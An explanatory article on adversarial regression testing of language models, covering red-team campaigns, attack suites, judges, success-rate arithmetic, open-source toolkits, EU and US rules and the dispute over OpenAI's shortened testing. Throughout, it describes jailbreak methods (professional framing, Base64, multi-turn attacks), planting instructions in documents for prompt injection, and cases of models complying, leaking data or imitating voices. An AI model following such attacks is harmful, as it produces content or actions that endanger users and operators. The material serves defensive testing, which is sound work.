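# Continuous Automated Adversarial Testing of AI Models: From Red-Team Campaigns to Regression Suites

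## What is adversarial regression testing, and how does it differ from a red-team campaign?

Adversarial regression testing means keeping a collection of attacks on an AI system and rerunning them whenever the system changes, to check whether protections that held before still hold. The systems are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and the applications companies build on them. Developers use regression testing alongside red-team campaigns, which are bounded exercises in which people, tools or both try to make an AI system fail, usually before launch. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "red teaming". *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses the term for adversarial testing, jailbreaking and everything related to them.

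Suppose a user tells an assistant that they study coercive relationships at a university and asks for a step-by-step account of how an abuser cuts a partner off from friends and family. The spring version of the assistant declines and suggests some published research. After a summer update, the same message produces a numbered plan. Franco (2026) found a similar pattern in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, using automated attacks on several models from the AI company Anthropic. Fable 5 almost never complied with harmful requests framed as professional work, while its successor, Fable 5.1, complied far more often. Franco used a different attacking model for each, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

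The researcher's message is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system that reads the material follows them instead of the user's request. Zhou (2026) points out in *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* that curious users, and even harmless queries that resemble an attack, can do the same damage without any attacker.

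### From software tests to attack suites

In ordinary software, a regression test is a stored check that programmers rerun after each change. For example, a shop's website might have a test that puts two items in the basket and checks that the total equals the sum of the prices. If a change to the delivery page breaks the total, the test fails and somebody investigates. The glossary entry *regression testing*, from the German software-testing company imbus, gives two standard definitions. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board, which certifies testers, concentrates on defects in unchanged parts of the software, while ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 also covers changes to the environment in which the software runs.

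That wider definition suits AI applications because many call a model that another company operates. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) describes providers that replace the model behind a service without telling the developers who depend on it. An application can therefore regress even when its developer has changed nothing.

An attack suite applies the same idea to attacks. It is a stored, versioned collection of adversarial tests that a team can rerun on another model or application. The suite in the example would hold the researcher's message, perhaps a few hundred others, and a rule for deciding when a reply counts as a failure. An adversarial regression test is a rerun of that suite after a change, such as a new tool, a rewording of the standing instructions that an application gives the model before every conversation, or a new checkpoint, which is a version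 of the model saved during training or at release.

Many of the attacks in a suite are static, meaning that they are fixed in advance and do not change in response to the target. Examples include a harmful request written in Base64, a way of encoding text, and the researcher's message, as long as nobody rewrites it after seeing the reply. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's replies or defences. For example, a person or an attacker model reads the refusal, rewords the request and tries again. Adaptive attacks are awkward to store because a transcript of a successful attempt is itself a static attack. To repeat an adaptive attack, a team has to store the procedure, including the attacker model, its instructions and the number of tries it gets.

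All of these parts belong to the suite's version. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the industry consortium MLCommons warns readers not to treat the change in overall score since release v0.5 as evidence that models have become safer, because the systems under test, starting prompts, attacks and evaluators all differ. Franco had a smaller version of this problem. The second round of attacks kept the same harmful requests, attack settings and final judges, but used a newer attacker model because the first was no longer the strongest available. A strict regression test would have changed only the target.

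### Where the analogy with software bends

Software that totals a shopping basket gives the same answer every time, but a language model chooses each word partly by chance, so it can refuse a message once and comply with the same message later. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At a temperature of zero the model should always choose the most likely word, but the AI laboratory Thinking Machines reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that the answers of commercial services still vary. Safety decisions vary too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent the same harmful requests to four small open models many times, and a minority of the requests drew a refusal on some runs and a partial or full answer on others.

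A single failed test therefore means less than it would in ordinary software, where it normally points to a bug. Ma and colleagues recommend testing over slices, which are groups of similar inputs, such as all requests about coercion. A slice fails when its overall result moves by more than a set threshold. They also recommend recording the prompt version along with the model version, since one update can improve the results of one wording and worsen those of another. Choosing the number of repeats and the size of the threshold is a statistical problem.

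The analogy is also imperfect because a pass is harder to define. The basket test compares two numbers, but a judge has to decide whether a paragraph about coercion is a failure. The judge may be a model, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a person. In a sample of successful attacks, Franco found replies that open by refusing, object that the request describes emotional abuse, and then list the manipulation tactics anyway as things "to recognise". A judge that reads only the opening will pass a reply like that. The two judge models that Larsen used also disagreed on some replies, even though they followed the same written instructions.

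A judge needs a sensible rule as well as a clear one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule under which any reply containing the word "hibiscus" counts as a failure. Every judge could apply it without error, but the results would have nothing to do with safety.

Once a team has a judge, it can calculate an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that the judge counts as successes. Readers need the denominator and the judging rule to interpret this figure. Suppose a team sends 100 stored requests ten times each, and the judge counts 30 successes, spread over 12 of the requests. The success rate is 3% per attempt but 12% per request. The gap widens with more tries, because a request with a chance *p* of succeeding on each try has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* chance of succeeding at least once in *K* tries. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a request with a 1%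 chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Franco states both the judging rule and the denominator, counting an attempt as a jailbreak when at least four of five judge models rate the reply harmful, and dividing by all attempts.

Some teams add a gate, a rule that blocks a release or code change when test results exceed a set limit. The term comes from software delivery, and *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes gates as decision checkpoints between a code change and its release. For the assistant in the example, a gate might block any update that raises the attack success rate on coercion requests above 2% of attempts.

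A limit of this kind gives developers a reason to train the model on the prompts in the suite. The model may then refuse the researcher's message but comply with a close paraphrase of it. Teams therefore keep held-out tests, which they do not use for training or tuning, to check whether a protection generalises to new inputs.

### Campaign and suite side by side

Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, use "campaign" to mean an effort that tests a particular model, system or area of concern. OpenAI first chooses testers to fit the risks it wants to examine. It then decides which version of the model they will get, gives them an interface and instructions, and sorts through their findings. The testers may be scientists, lawyers, doctors or people who know the politics of a region, and in exploratory work they can attack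 the model however they choose. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, sets out a more formal process in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), with eight phases that run from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation to reporting and remediation.

| | Red-team campaign | Rerun of an attack suite |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | People with relevant expertise, from inside or outside the company, often with automated tools | Software that replays stored prompts or runs a stored attack procedure |
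| What is fixed | The scope, the period and the versions under test; testers can invent attacks as they go | The attacks, the number of tries, the judge and its rule; the model or application changes |
| When it happens | Usually once, before a launch | After each change to the model, the prompt or the application |
| What comes out | Examples of failures, with a category, a severity rating and the tester's notes | Attack success rates, and a list of the results that moved |
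| Cost to repeat | High: the company has to recruit, brief and pay people again | Usually low: computing time, plus upkeep of the tests and the judge |
| Question it answers | What can go wrong with this system, including in ways nobody has listed? | Do the protections that held before the change still hold? |

The difference in cost is large enough to affect how companies work. Ahmad and colleagues say that smaller organisations may lack the time and money for external red teaming at scale, and that its findings can go out of date when the developer updates the system. They therefore recommend turning the testers' prompts into evaluations that a company can repeat quickly and cheaply. Suites that replay fixed prompts cost little to run, but those that use adaptive attacks cost more because they repeatedly call the attacker model, the target and often a scoring model. Franco gave up one such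 attack on Fable 5.1 because of the expense.

Red-team campaigns and regression tests differ more in the kind of evidence they need than in automation, since a campaign can also be fully automated. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof," in which one example, such as a model imitating a customer's voice, is enough to show that the behavior can happen, whatever its rate. A regression test compares two versions, so it depends on a rate that means the same thing for both.

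### Three meanings of a "new" failure

The central question about repeated testing is whether it finds new kinds of failure or mainly rechecks known ones. The answer depends on which of three different results people mean by "new".

One possibility is that an old failure has returned. The researcher's message was already in the suite, the spring version refused it, and the summer version complies. The developers already knew about the request and its danger, so they have learned only that the protection is gone. The same thing happens when a repair stops working. Software testers have a separate name for checking a repair. According to imbus' glossary *The software testing technical terms*, a confirmation test shows that a failure does not recur after its cause has been fixed. A newly repaired jailbreak gets a confirmation test first, and the same prompt can then stay in the suite as a regression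 test for every later change.

Another is a new prompt that triggers a known failure type. A failure type is a class of unwanted behaviour with a common cause, rather than a single prompt that triggers it. Suppose the developers repair the summer version so that it refuses the researcher, and it then complies with a novelist who wants the same plan for a chapter. The novelist's message was not in the suite, but it triggers the same behaviour for the same reason, which is that the model treats a claimed profession as a good reason to help. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got past its existing defences against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", roughly, descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden subject. Automated tools can generate such prompt variations in large numbers, much as continuous fuzzing feeds unexpected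 inputs to software around the clock.

The last is a new failure type. When testers tried the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. A suite of harmful written requests would not have provoked this, and even if it had, a judge told to look for harmful text would have recorded a pass. So a team that wants to find new failure types has to try new inputs and also look at outputs that its current judging rule does not cover.

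Whether a new prompt reveals a new failure type is partly a matter of judgement. Visual synonyms, for example, could be counted as a new type, because the cause was a defence that did not recognise indirect descriptions. A team that sorts failures into narrow categories will report more new types than a team that uses broad ones, even if both have seen the same replies. One practical check is whether the repair for the known failure also stops the new example. If training the model to be wary of claimed professions stops prompts from self-described novelists as well as self-described researchers, the two belong to one type. Anyone who reports a count of new failure types should also publish the list of known types, because readers need it to interpret the count, just as they need the denominator to interpret an attack success rate.

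A newly discovered failure can also predate the latest update. If a team adds the novelist's message to its suite after the summer release and the attack succeeds, the spring version might have complied too. The team can find out by running the test on the spring checkpoint. A company that uses someone else's model may not have that option, since providers withdraw old versions on their own schedule, as Ma and colleagues observe.

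## Why did developers move from single campaigns to repeated testing?

Developers began repeating their tests mainly because their systems were changing faster than human teams could re-examine them. OpenAI gives this reason, and its launch record supports it. Cost helps explain why developers automated the repeated tests. Customers and regulators have also pushed developers toward repeated testing, though there is less evidence of their influence.

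### From expert campaigns to automated suites

OpenAI has asked outside experts to attack its major models since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to Ahmad and colleagues. That year, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, an early account of a laboratory's methods. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Ethan Perez and colleagues, also dates from 2022 and describes using one model to write attacks on another. Automated attacks are about as old as these campaigns, so their invention cannot by itself explain the move to repeated testing.

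For GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI looked for testers who knew the natural sciences, cybersecurity, or how a model might act on its own and seek power. They found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, and OpenAI then built further evaluations to test whether one model could decrypt text that another had encrypted. OpenAI turned findings into tests more systematically with its image generator, DALL-E 3. Testers found gaps in the protections against misleading images, sexual content and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, and used a classifier to check that the system refused or safely rewrote each one.

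By November 2024, Ahmad and colleagues were recommending this conversion. They add that if a model should refuse certain requests, the resulting metrics can show whether it still refuses them as it evolves. This is adversarial regression testing, though they don't use the term.

In April 2025 OpenAI made automated tests its standard first check for dangerous capabilities. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on severe risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, every covered model goes through a suite of "scalable evaluations" before deployment. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would indicate that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. It also plans "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies, to check that the automated tests measure the right things.

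The framework is good evidence that OpenAI wanted to repeat its tests more often, but weaker evidence that it wanted to repeat attack suites in particular. The scalable evaluations measure what a model can do, so OpenAI runs them on a version that almost never refuses. Their scores don't show whether the public version would resist a jailbreak. OpenAI also expects that most launches will need few new safeguards and little stress-testing beyond what it did for earlier launches. A team worried about regressions would want to repeat the old stress tests too, because an update can weaken a safeguard that used to work.

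*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds commitments on the timing of evaluations in nine of the twelve company policies it compares. For example, Microsoft promises an assessment at least every six months, while Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims for one every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. These schedules mostly concern dangerous capabilities, although Amazon also promises to evaluate its safeguards before deploying a frontier model.

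By 2026, repeated capability testing was an established part of company policy. Repeated attacks had also become a product that companies sold to businesses building applications on other people's models.

### How well each explanation fits

OpenAI explains the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the new policy. It says that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests have to keep up. The company's lists of launches support this. Ahmad and colleagues name five system cards, the safety reports that accompany a launch, that describe red teaming in 2023 and 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4V, DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and o1. Less than five months after their paper, the April 2025 post named four further launches with published safety findings: Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The lists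 count slightly different things, and Operator and deep research are products built on models, but the increase is large. If each of those four launches had received the six months of testing that the Financial Times reported for GPT-4, the campaigns would have taken two years to run one after another.

Applications also change between releases, so speed of release cannot be the whole explanation. Suppose a shop gives its customer-service assistant permission to issue refunds. The model has not changed, but a jailbreak that used to produce a rude reply can now cost the shop money. Ahmad and colleagues also point out that testers of an early version may never see all the protections that users will meet, since some, such as the detection of abusive accounts, only operate fully after launch. For companies that do not train models, changes to prompts, documents and tools are probably the more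 important reason to test again.

A system can also become less safe without changing, because attackers learn. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to elicit them. The same reasoning applies to jailbreaks. Rerunning a static suite does not help much, because the same attacks will produce roughly the same results. The team has to add new attacks, which is harder to automate than rerunning old ones.

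Cost alone does not explain why developers changed course when they did, because campaigns were expensive from the start. It became a serious obstacle once developers wanted to test every few weeks. Ahmad and colleagues add that testers may suffer psychological harm from spending their days thinking like attackers and reading harmful material. They also expect testing to demand more expertise as models improve, because fewer people will be able to judge whether, say, an answer about laboratory methods is dangerous. Automation relieves people of the repetitive work, but it does not supply that judgement.

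Evidence of customer demand comes almost entirely from sellers, who have an interest in reporting it. OpenAI (2026) says that more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust the tools of Promptfoo, a testing company, but does not say how often those companies use the tools or for what. The security chief of ASAPP, which sells AI systems for customer service, claims that buyers now want more than a vendor's assurances. Still, OpenAI was willing to buy Promptfoo, which suggests that it at least expects the demand to be real.

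### What the rules require

Regulation came too late to have caused the early part of the shift. OpenAI published its paper on external testing and its new framework before the European Union issued detailed guidance in July 2025. But developers could anticipate the rules, because the EU had adopted its AI Act in 2024. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing.

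The guidance is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published on a website about the Act, the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was to begin a year later.

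The Code's safety chapter has two levels of testing. At the lighter level, companies that sign the Code promise to run evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they define by time, computing power, stage of development or similar measures. These evaluations may be automated, need not be adversarial and are exempt from the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation.

A full assessment does have to meet those standards. It must test how well the company's safeguards hold up under attacks such as jailbreaking and hostile fine-tuning (retraining a model to remove its protections). The depth of the tests depends on how much the company relies on those safeguards when it judges the risk acceptable. A company carries out a full assessment before it puts a model on the European market and repeats it if it has reason to think its safety case no longer holds. For its most capable models,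 it also repeats the assessment at least every six months.

The Code therefore leads to repeated adversarial testing of the most capable models, but it makes a large exception, since companies need not duplicate earlier work that is still appropriate. It does not require companies to keep an attack suite and rerun it after each update. The closest requirement is that they explain in their reports how evaluation scores compare across versions of a model.

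American rules require less. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, without requiring developers to repeat it, and directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024 suggests regular adversarial testing, but following it is voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It requires repeated reporting but lets developers choose the tests.

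### A market for continuous testing

OpenAI announced on 9 March 2026 that it had agreed to buy Promptfoo. Promptfoo makes software, part of it open source, that runs automated attacks on AI applications and scores the replies. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms, and the deal was still subject to the usual closing conditions at the time.

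OpenAI plans to build the software into Frontier, its platform for companies that create and manage AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Companies could test their agents for prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks and tool misuse while building them. The platform would also keep records so that companies could track changes over time and show auditors what they had tested. Attack suites would then run alongside developers' ordinary software tests.

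Promptfoo's software was already part of other companies' products. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes Continuous Red Teaming, a service in which ASAPP runs Promptfoo's tests on its own systems and records the attack success rate for each model update. The tests cover more than 50 types of vulnerability, including poisoned documents, leaks of personal data between conversations, and attempts to make an assistant make unauthorized commitments.

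ASAPP's term "continuous" refers to how often the tests run, and its long list of vulnerability types covers only known ones. ASAPP also says that it uses automated graders to minimise human bias, but automated judges have their own inconsistencies, as Larsen's did. The announcement gives no attack success rates, so customers cannot use it to compare ASAPP with a competitor.

### The dispute over shortened testing

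On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter. GPT-4 had received six months of testing, while testers of the newer o3 had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester, who called the haste reckless and thought the company should be growing more cautious.

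Besides the complaint about time, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays two others from the Financial Times report. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse, such as help with biological weapons, using models fine-tuned for the purpose, but had done so only with older and weaker models. Testers had also examined checkpoints that OpenAI then developed further, which a former employee called bad practice.

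OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said that the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, and that no common standard required fine-tuning. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the new Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published four days after the article.

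The framework only partly addresses the critics' concerns. OpenAI says it will continue the expert deep dives alongside the automated tests, but its rules allow it to skip them for a particular model. If the automated scores stay below their thresholds, OpenAI's internal safety group may conclude that the model lacks the dangerous capability and recommend no further action. Human testing can therefore be skipped when the automated tests have misjudged a model, which is when it would be most useful. Whether this has happened is unknown, since the anonymous accounts do not say what the testers would have found with more time.

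Repeated testing would help settle the argument over checkpoints. If the final model is almost identical to the one the experts tested, OpenAI can rerun the experts' successful attacks on both and publish the difference. That would take far less time than a second campaign, but matching results would cover only the failures the experts had already found.

The European Commission has since given at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for designing, running and analysing most of the evaluations in a full assessment. A few days would fall well short of that, though a company with a mature automated suite might argue that it needs less time because it has already built and debugged its tests.

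### The dispute over who owns the tests

The Promptfoo purchase creates a conflict of interest. Once the deal closes, a bank that uses Promptfoo's software to compare an OpenAI model with a competitor's will be relying on a test that OpenAI maintains. Even without cheating, OpenAI could gain an advantage on the standard attacks, because its engineers know their own models' weaknesses best and would naturally fix those first. Ahmad and colleagues give a similar reason for bringing in outside testers, namely that independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

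OpenAI's best reply is that it has promised to continue the open-source project. Anyone can read the public code, check whether the attacks favour one supplier, and copy the software if they dislike its direction. OpenAI, like every other developer, could already read the public tests before the purchase. But the purchase does change who decides which attacks to add and how quickly to retire old ones.

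Open code does not determine how customers' results are handled, and those results could show a model developer where its rivals are weak. Companies that sign the EU Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without permission. That promise protects evaluators who are testing the company's own models under the Code, and it would not obviously cover a bank that runs commercial software on a rival developer's model. OpenAI's announcement does not address how customers' results are handled. A bank that wants an independent comparison can keep its own held-out attacks and run them separately.

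## How does an automated attack suite produce a score?

An automated attack suite produces its score, the attack success rate, in several steps, and choices at each step affect the result. These include how the attacks disguise a request, whether they target a bare model or a finished application, and how the suite handles tests that break before finishing. Two teams testing the same model with the same list of harmful requests can therefore report quite different rates.

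Four open-source toolkits illustrate the process: NVIDIA's garak; Microsoft's PyRIT; Promptfoo, from the company that OpenAI agreed in March 2026 to buy; and Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models.

### One test from start to finish

A test starts with a goal, a plain description of what the attacker wants. For the assistant in the earlier example, the goal might be to get a step-by-step plan for cutting a partner off from friends and family. The suite needs to keep the goal separate from the prompt, because the prompt may disguise it and the judge has to check the response against it.

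The software then turns the goal into a prompt. The simplest methods follow fixed rules, such as encoding the request in Base64, swapping letters for numbers, or pasting the request into a known jailbreak template. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* classifies these as static strategies. Its dynamic strategies are mostly adaptive attacks that stop when the target complies or the budget runs out, and its multi-turn strategies spread the attack over a whole conversation. Promptfoo estimates that Base64 raises the attack success rate by 20–30% and that most multi-turn attacks raise it by 70–90%, but these figures will not hold for every target. Promptfoo also notes that static attacks are easy to detect and that model developers have often patched them.

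Next, the software sends the prompt to the target, which can be a model alone or an application with standing instructions, documents and tools. The developers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, recommend testing the real agent, since risks such as data theft only appear when the tools are present. Testing the model alone is still useful for finding out why an attack failed. If the application blocks a request, the model may have refused it or a filter in front of the model may have caught it, and a team that later replaces the filter will want to know which.

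Testing for prompt injection takes an extra step. The tester plants instructions in a document or web page, then asks the application an ordinary question that leads it to that source. Microsoft explains that PyRIT supports this by treating a file store as a target too. One part of the test writes to the store, and another questions the application that reads from it.

The target's replies vary by chance, so the software usually sends each prompt several times. garak asks for ten replies per prompt by default, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Researchers often use fewer. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), which compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, sampled each of its 35 attack variants three times per model. If the target is an agent, the software should also record its tool calls and their arguments, or the judge will have only the agent's written replies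 to score.

The judge then applies its rule to each reply, and the software saves the result. For each prompt, garak writes a line with the attack settings, replies and verdicts, and it keeps a separate log of successful attacks. PyRIT stores the prompt's original and transformed wording. This is essential when a language model transformed the prompt, because it would probably produce different wording next time.

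Saved replies also let a team change the judge safely. In Inspect, a team can apply a new judge to an old log without querying the target again, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* describes. If a team replaces its judge between the spring and summer versions of the assistant, it can run the new judge on the spring replies too and see how much of the change in the score came from the judge.

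### How the toolkits divide the work

The toolkits have different names for the same parts. garak calls its judges detectors, PyRIT and Inspect call them scorers, and Promptfoo calls them graders.

garak works like a network scanner, a program that sends messages to computers and examines what comes back. In the design that Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024), in *garak*, set out, each "probe" sends prompts meant to trigger one kind of weakness, and detectors examine the replies. A "generator" is the connection to the target, while "buffs" alter the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. A controlling program called the harness matches each probe with suitable detectors. Most probes follow a fixed plan, but one uses a small attacker model that responds to what the target writes.

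Derczynski and colleagues say it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark, because runs can use different settings and a failure in one application may be harmless in another. A regression test avoids part of this problem because the team runs the same probes on the same application. The team still has to decide which failures matter for that application, and the list for a children's homework helper should differ from the list for a tool for malware analysts.

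PyRIT suits teams that want to build their own attacks. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes six parts: datasets of prompts, converters that transform them, targets, scorers, a memory that stores every exchange, and orchestrators that join the other parts into an attack. In the current version, components called "attacks" do the orchestrators' job. The parts are interchangeable, so the attacker model and the judge model connect in the same way as the target. In a multi-turn attack, the attacker model writes a message, converters may alter it, the target replies, and a scorer decides whether the attack has reached its goal. If it has not, the attacker model uses the reply to write its next message.

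Lopez Munoz and colleagues tested PyRIT on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. With GPT-4o as the attacker, PyRIT extracted the passwords for the first four of ten levels. For routine reruns, Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* describes "scenarios", which bundle attacks, data and judging so that one command can run them.

Promptfoo builds an attack from a plugin, which writes harmful inputs of a given type based on a description of the application's purpose, and a strategy, which determines how to deliver them. A team can use the same hate speech plugin with Base64 encoding, then with a multi-turn conversation. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plugins in six categories, which helps teams assemble a large suite quickly. The plugins write new inputs, though, so a team that wants a regression test has to save the inputs and rerun them.

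Promptfoo's retry option comes closer to regression testing because it brings back earlier failures. *Retry Strategy* gives the example of a team that asks for five hate-speech tests. The software writes five new ones, looks up the old failures for that target, removes duplicates and keeps the five most relevant. Later strategies can then build on these tests. The selection can change between runs, so their success rates are not directly comparable. The software also finds old failures by the target's label and searches only a local database. It would therefore miss earlier failures if a team gave each model version a new label, and it would not show a developer the failures a colleague had found on another computer.

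Inspect is a general framework for evaluating AI models and agents. A task in Inspect consists of a dataset, a "solver" that produces the answer, and a scorer. The solver may be a single call to a model or an agent that uses tools for an hour. Unlike Promptfoo, Inspect does not write attacks automatically, so a team usually supplies them in the dataset or builds them into the solver. Its advantage for regression testing is that a team can export the settings of a finished run, including the judge model, to a file and rerun the test with the same settings.

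The table gives the latest releases listed in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) as of 9 November 2026. The site based its comparison on the projects' own documents and did not test the tools. It also describes Promptfoo as now part of OpenAI.

| Toolkit | Latest release | Where the attacks come from | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 0.17.1 (16 October 2026) | A library of probes | A broad scan of a model for known weaknesses |
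| PyRIT | 1.1.0 (4 September 2026) | Datasets, converters and attack programs | Security teams that script their own multi-turn attacks |
| Promptfoo | 0.125.1 (25 October 2026) | Plugins and strategies | Testing an application whenever its code changes |
| Inspect | 0.3.288 (7 November 2026) | The team's own tasks, or over 200 ready-made evaluations | Agents, custom judges and repeatable conditions |

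All four projects released a version within the ten weeks before that date. An update can add attacks or change a judge, so the suite's version should include the toolkit's release number.

### Four kinds of judge

The judge that needs the least computing power searches the reply for fixed text. For one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, garak looks for phrases such as "successfully jailbroken". This rule counts a reply as a success if it contains such a phrase but nothing harmful, and as a refusal if it gives a harmful plan without one. String matching works better when the attacker wants one exact piece of text, such as a password, but it can still miss a disguised answer. In one of the Gandalf conversations, the chatbot gave up the password with a space between the letters. A search for the normal spelling would have missed it, but the language model acting as judge recognised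 it.

Some scoring rules depend on facts outside the test. For example, garak checks whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malware. The detector looks the name up in public package lists. If an attacker registers the package between two runs, the same reply will fail in the first run and pass in the second, even though the advice is now more dangerous.

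A classifier gives each reply a score, and the team chooses the cutoff above which a reply counts as a failure. garak's toxicity classifier, for example, uses a cutoff of 0.5. A toxicity classifier is suited to insults and threats, but it might give a low score to a polite, well-organised plan for isolating a partner. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares a commercial content filter with GPT-4o on violent material, using replies that human raters had scored from 0 to 1. The filter's scores differed from the human scores by 0.24 on average and GPT-4o's by 0.16, but the filter gave the same scores every time and took about a quarter as long.

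A regression test looks only for change, so it can use a judge that is slightly too lenient if the judge is equally lenient about both versions of the model. But a new model may write differently, and the judge's errors may change with the style. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a detector may need fresh human labels for each new model before anyone can measure the detector's accuracy.

Language models are the most flexible judges because they can follow a written rule and take the attack's goal into account. Their performance depends heavily on the question they are asked. Microsoft compared several versions of a language-model judge with human labels. One version had GPT-4o look for a refusal and counted everything else as a successful attack. It caught 96% of the real successes, but 24% of the replies it flagged were false alarms. Another version asked GPT-4o directly whether the attack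 had achieved its objective. Only 11% of its flags were false alarms, but it missed 30% of the real successes. Their overall accuracy was almost the same, at 83% and 81%, so a team could not choose between them on accuracy alone. A team that reviews every flagged reply by hand would probably prefer the first version, despite its false alarms.

Small changes to a judge's setup can also affect its accuracy. Microsoft lists two judges of the same type, with the same model and temperature, whose accuracy differs by seven percentage points, probably because their instructions differ. PyRIT calculates an identity code from a judge's model, instructions and settings and stores accuracy results under that code, so changing any of these creates a new judge with no accuracy results yet.

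Judge models also make mistakes when they know too little about the application. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, by the security firm NVISO, describes using Promptfoo to test a chatbot with one tool for the weather, one for company documents and one for sending email. Ordinary users were allowed only the weather tool, but nothing in the code enforced this, so the chatbot had to refuse on its own. The judge passed 93.33% of the tests. A manual review found one more failure, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. Since one test changed the result by 6.67 points, there must have been only 15 tests, and the judge had missed one of the two failures. Promptfoo's retry option reuses only tests that the judge marked as failures, so it would leave out a missed failure like this one until somebody corrected the verdict.

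Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* recommends giving the judge model (GPT-5 by default) a full description of the application. Promptfoo's *Best Practices for Configuring AI Red Teaming* adds that a few well-chosen examples with correct verdicts quickly improve the grading. Inspect lets several models vote on each reply, which helps when one model makes unusual errors but does little when all of them apply the same bad rule.

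For agents, a judge can check what happened as well as what the agent wrote. In one of NVISO's tests, a user without permission asked for a confidential price list, and the judge marked the chatbot's response as a failure because it presented its reply as the file's contents. A judge that reads only text would give the same verdict if the chatbot had made everything up. Promptfoo can check which tools an agent used and with what arguments, and Inspect's scorers can examine the isolated computer environment where an agent has been working.

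These checks cover only the actions that someone listed. If a test monitors only the refund tool of a shop's AI assistant, the assistant will pass even if it emails the attacker a discount code. If the test counts only completed refunds, the assistant will pass when it tries to issue one while the payment service is down. An assistant can also leak confidential information in an ordinary reply, without taking any forbidden action, so a suite for agents needs a judge for the text as well.

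### From verdicts to a rate

Suppose a team has 200 goals, applies five transformations to each, and takes five samples of each combination. One transformation leaves the request unchanged, as a baseline for the others. The suite makes 200 × 5 × 5 = 5,000 calls to the target. If the judge counts 300 successes, the attack success rate per attempt is 6%.

An overall success rate of 6% can hide large differences between transformations. Perhaps presenting the request as academic research succeeded in 200 of 1,000 attempts, or 20%, while the other four transformations each succeeded in 25 of 1,000, or 2.5%. If the team then adds 1,000 attempts using a sixth transformation that never works, the overall rate falls to 300 in 6,000, or 5%, although the model is no safer. Reporting the rate for each transformation avoids both problems.

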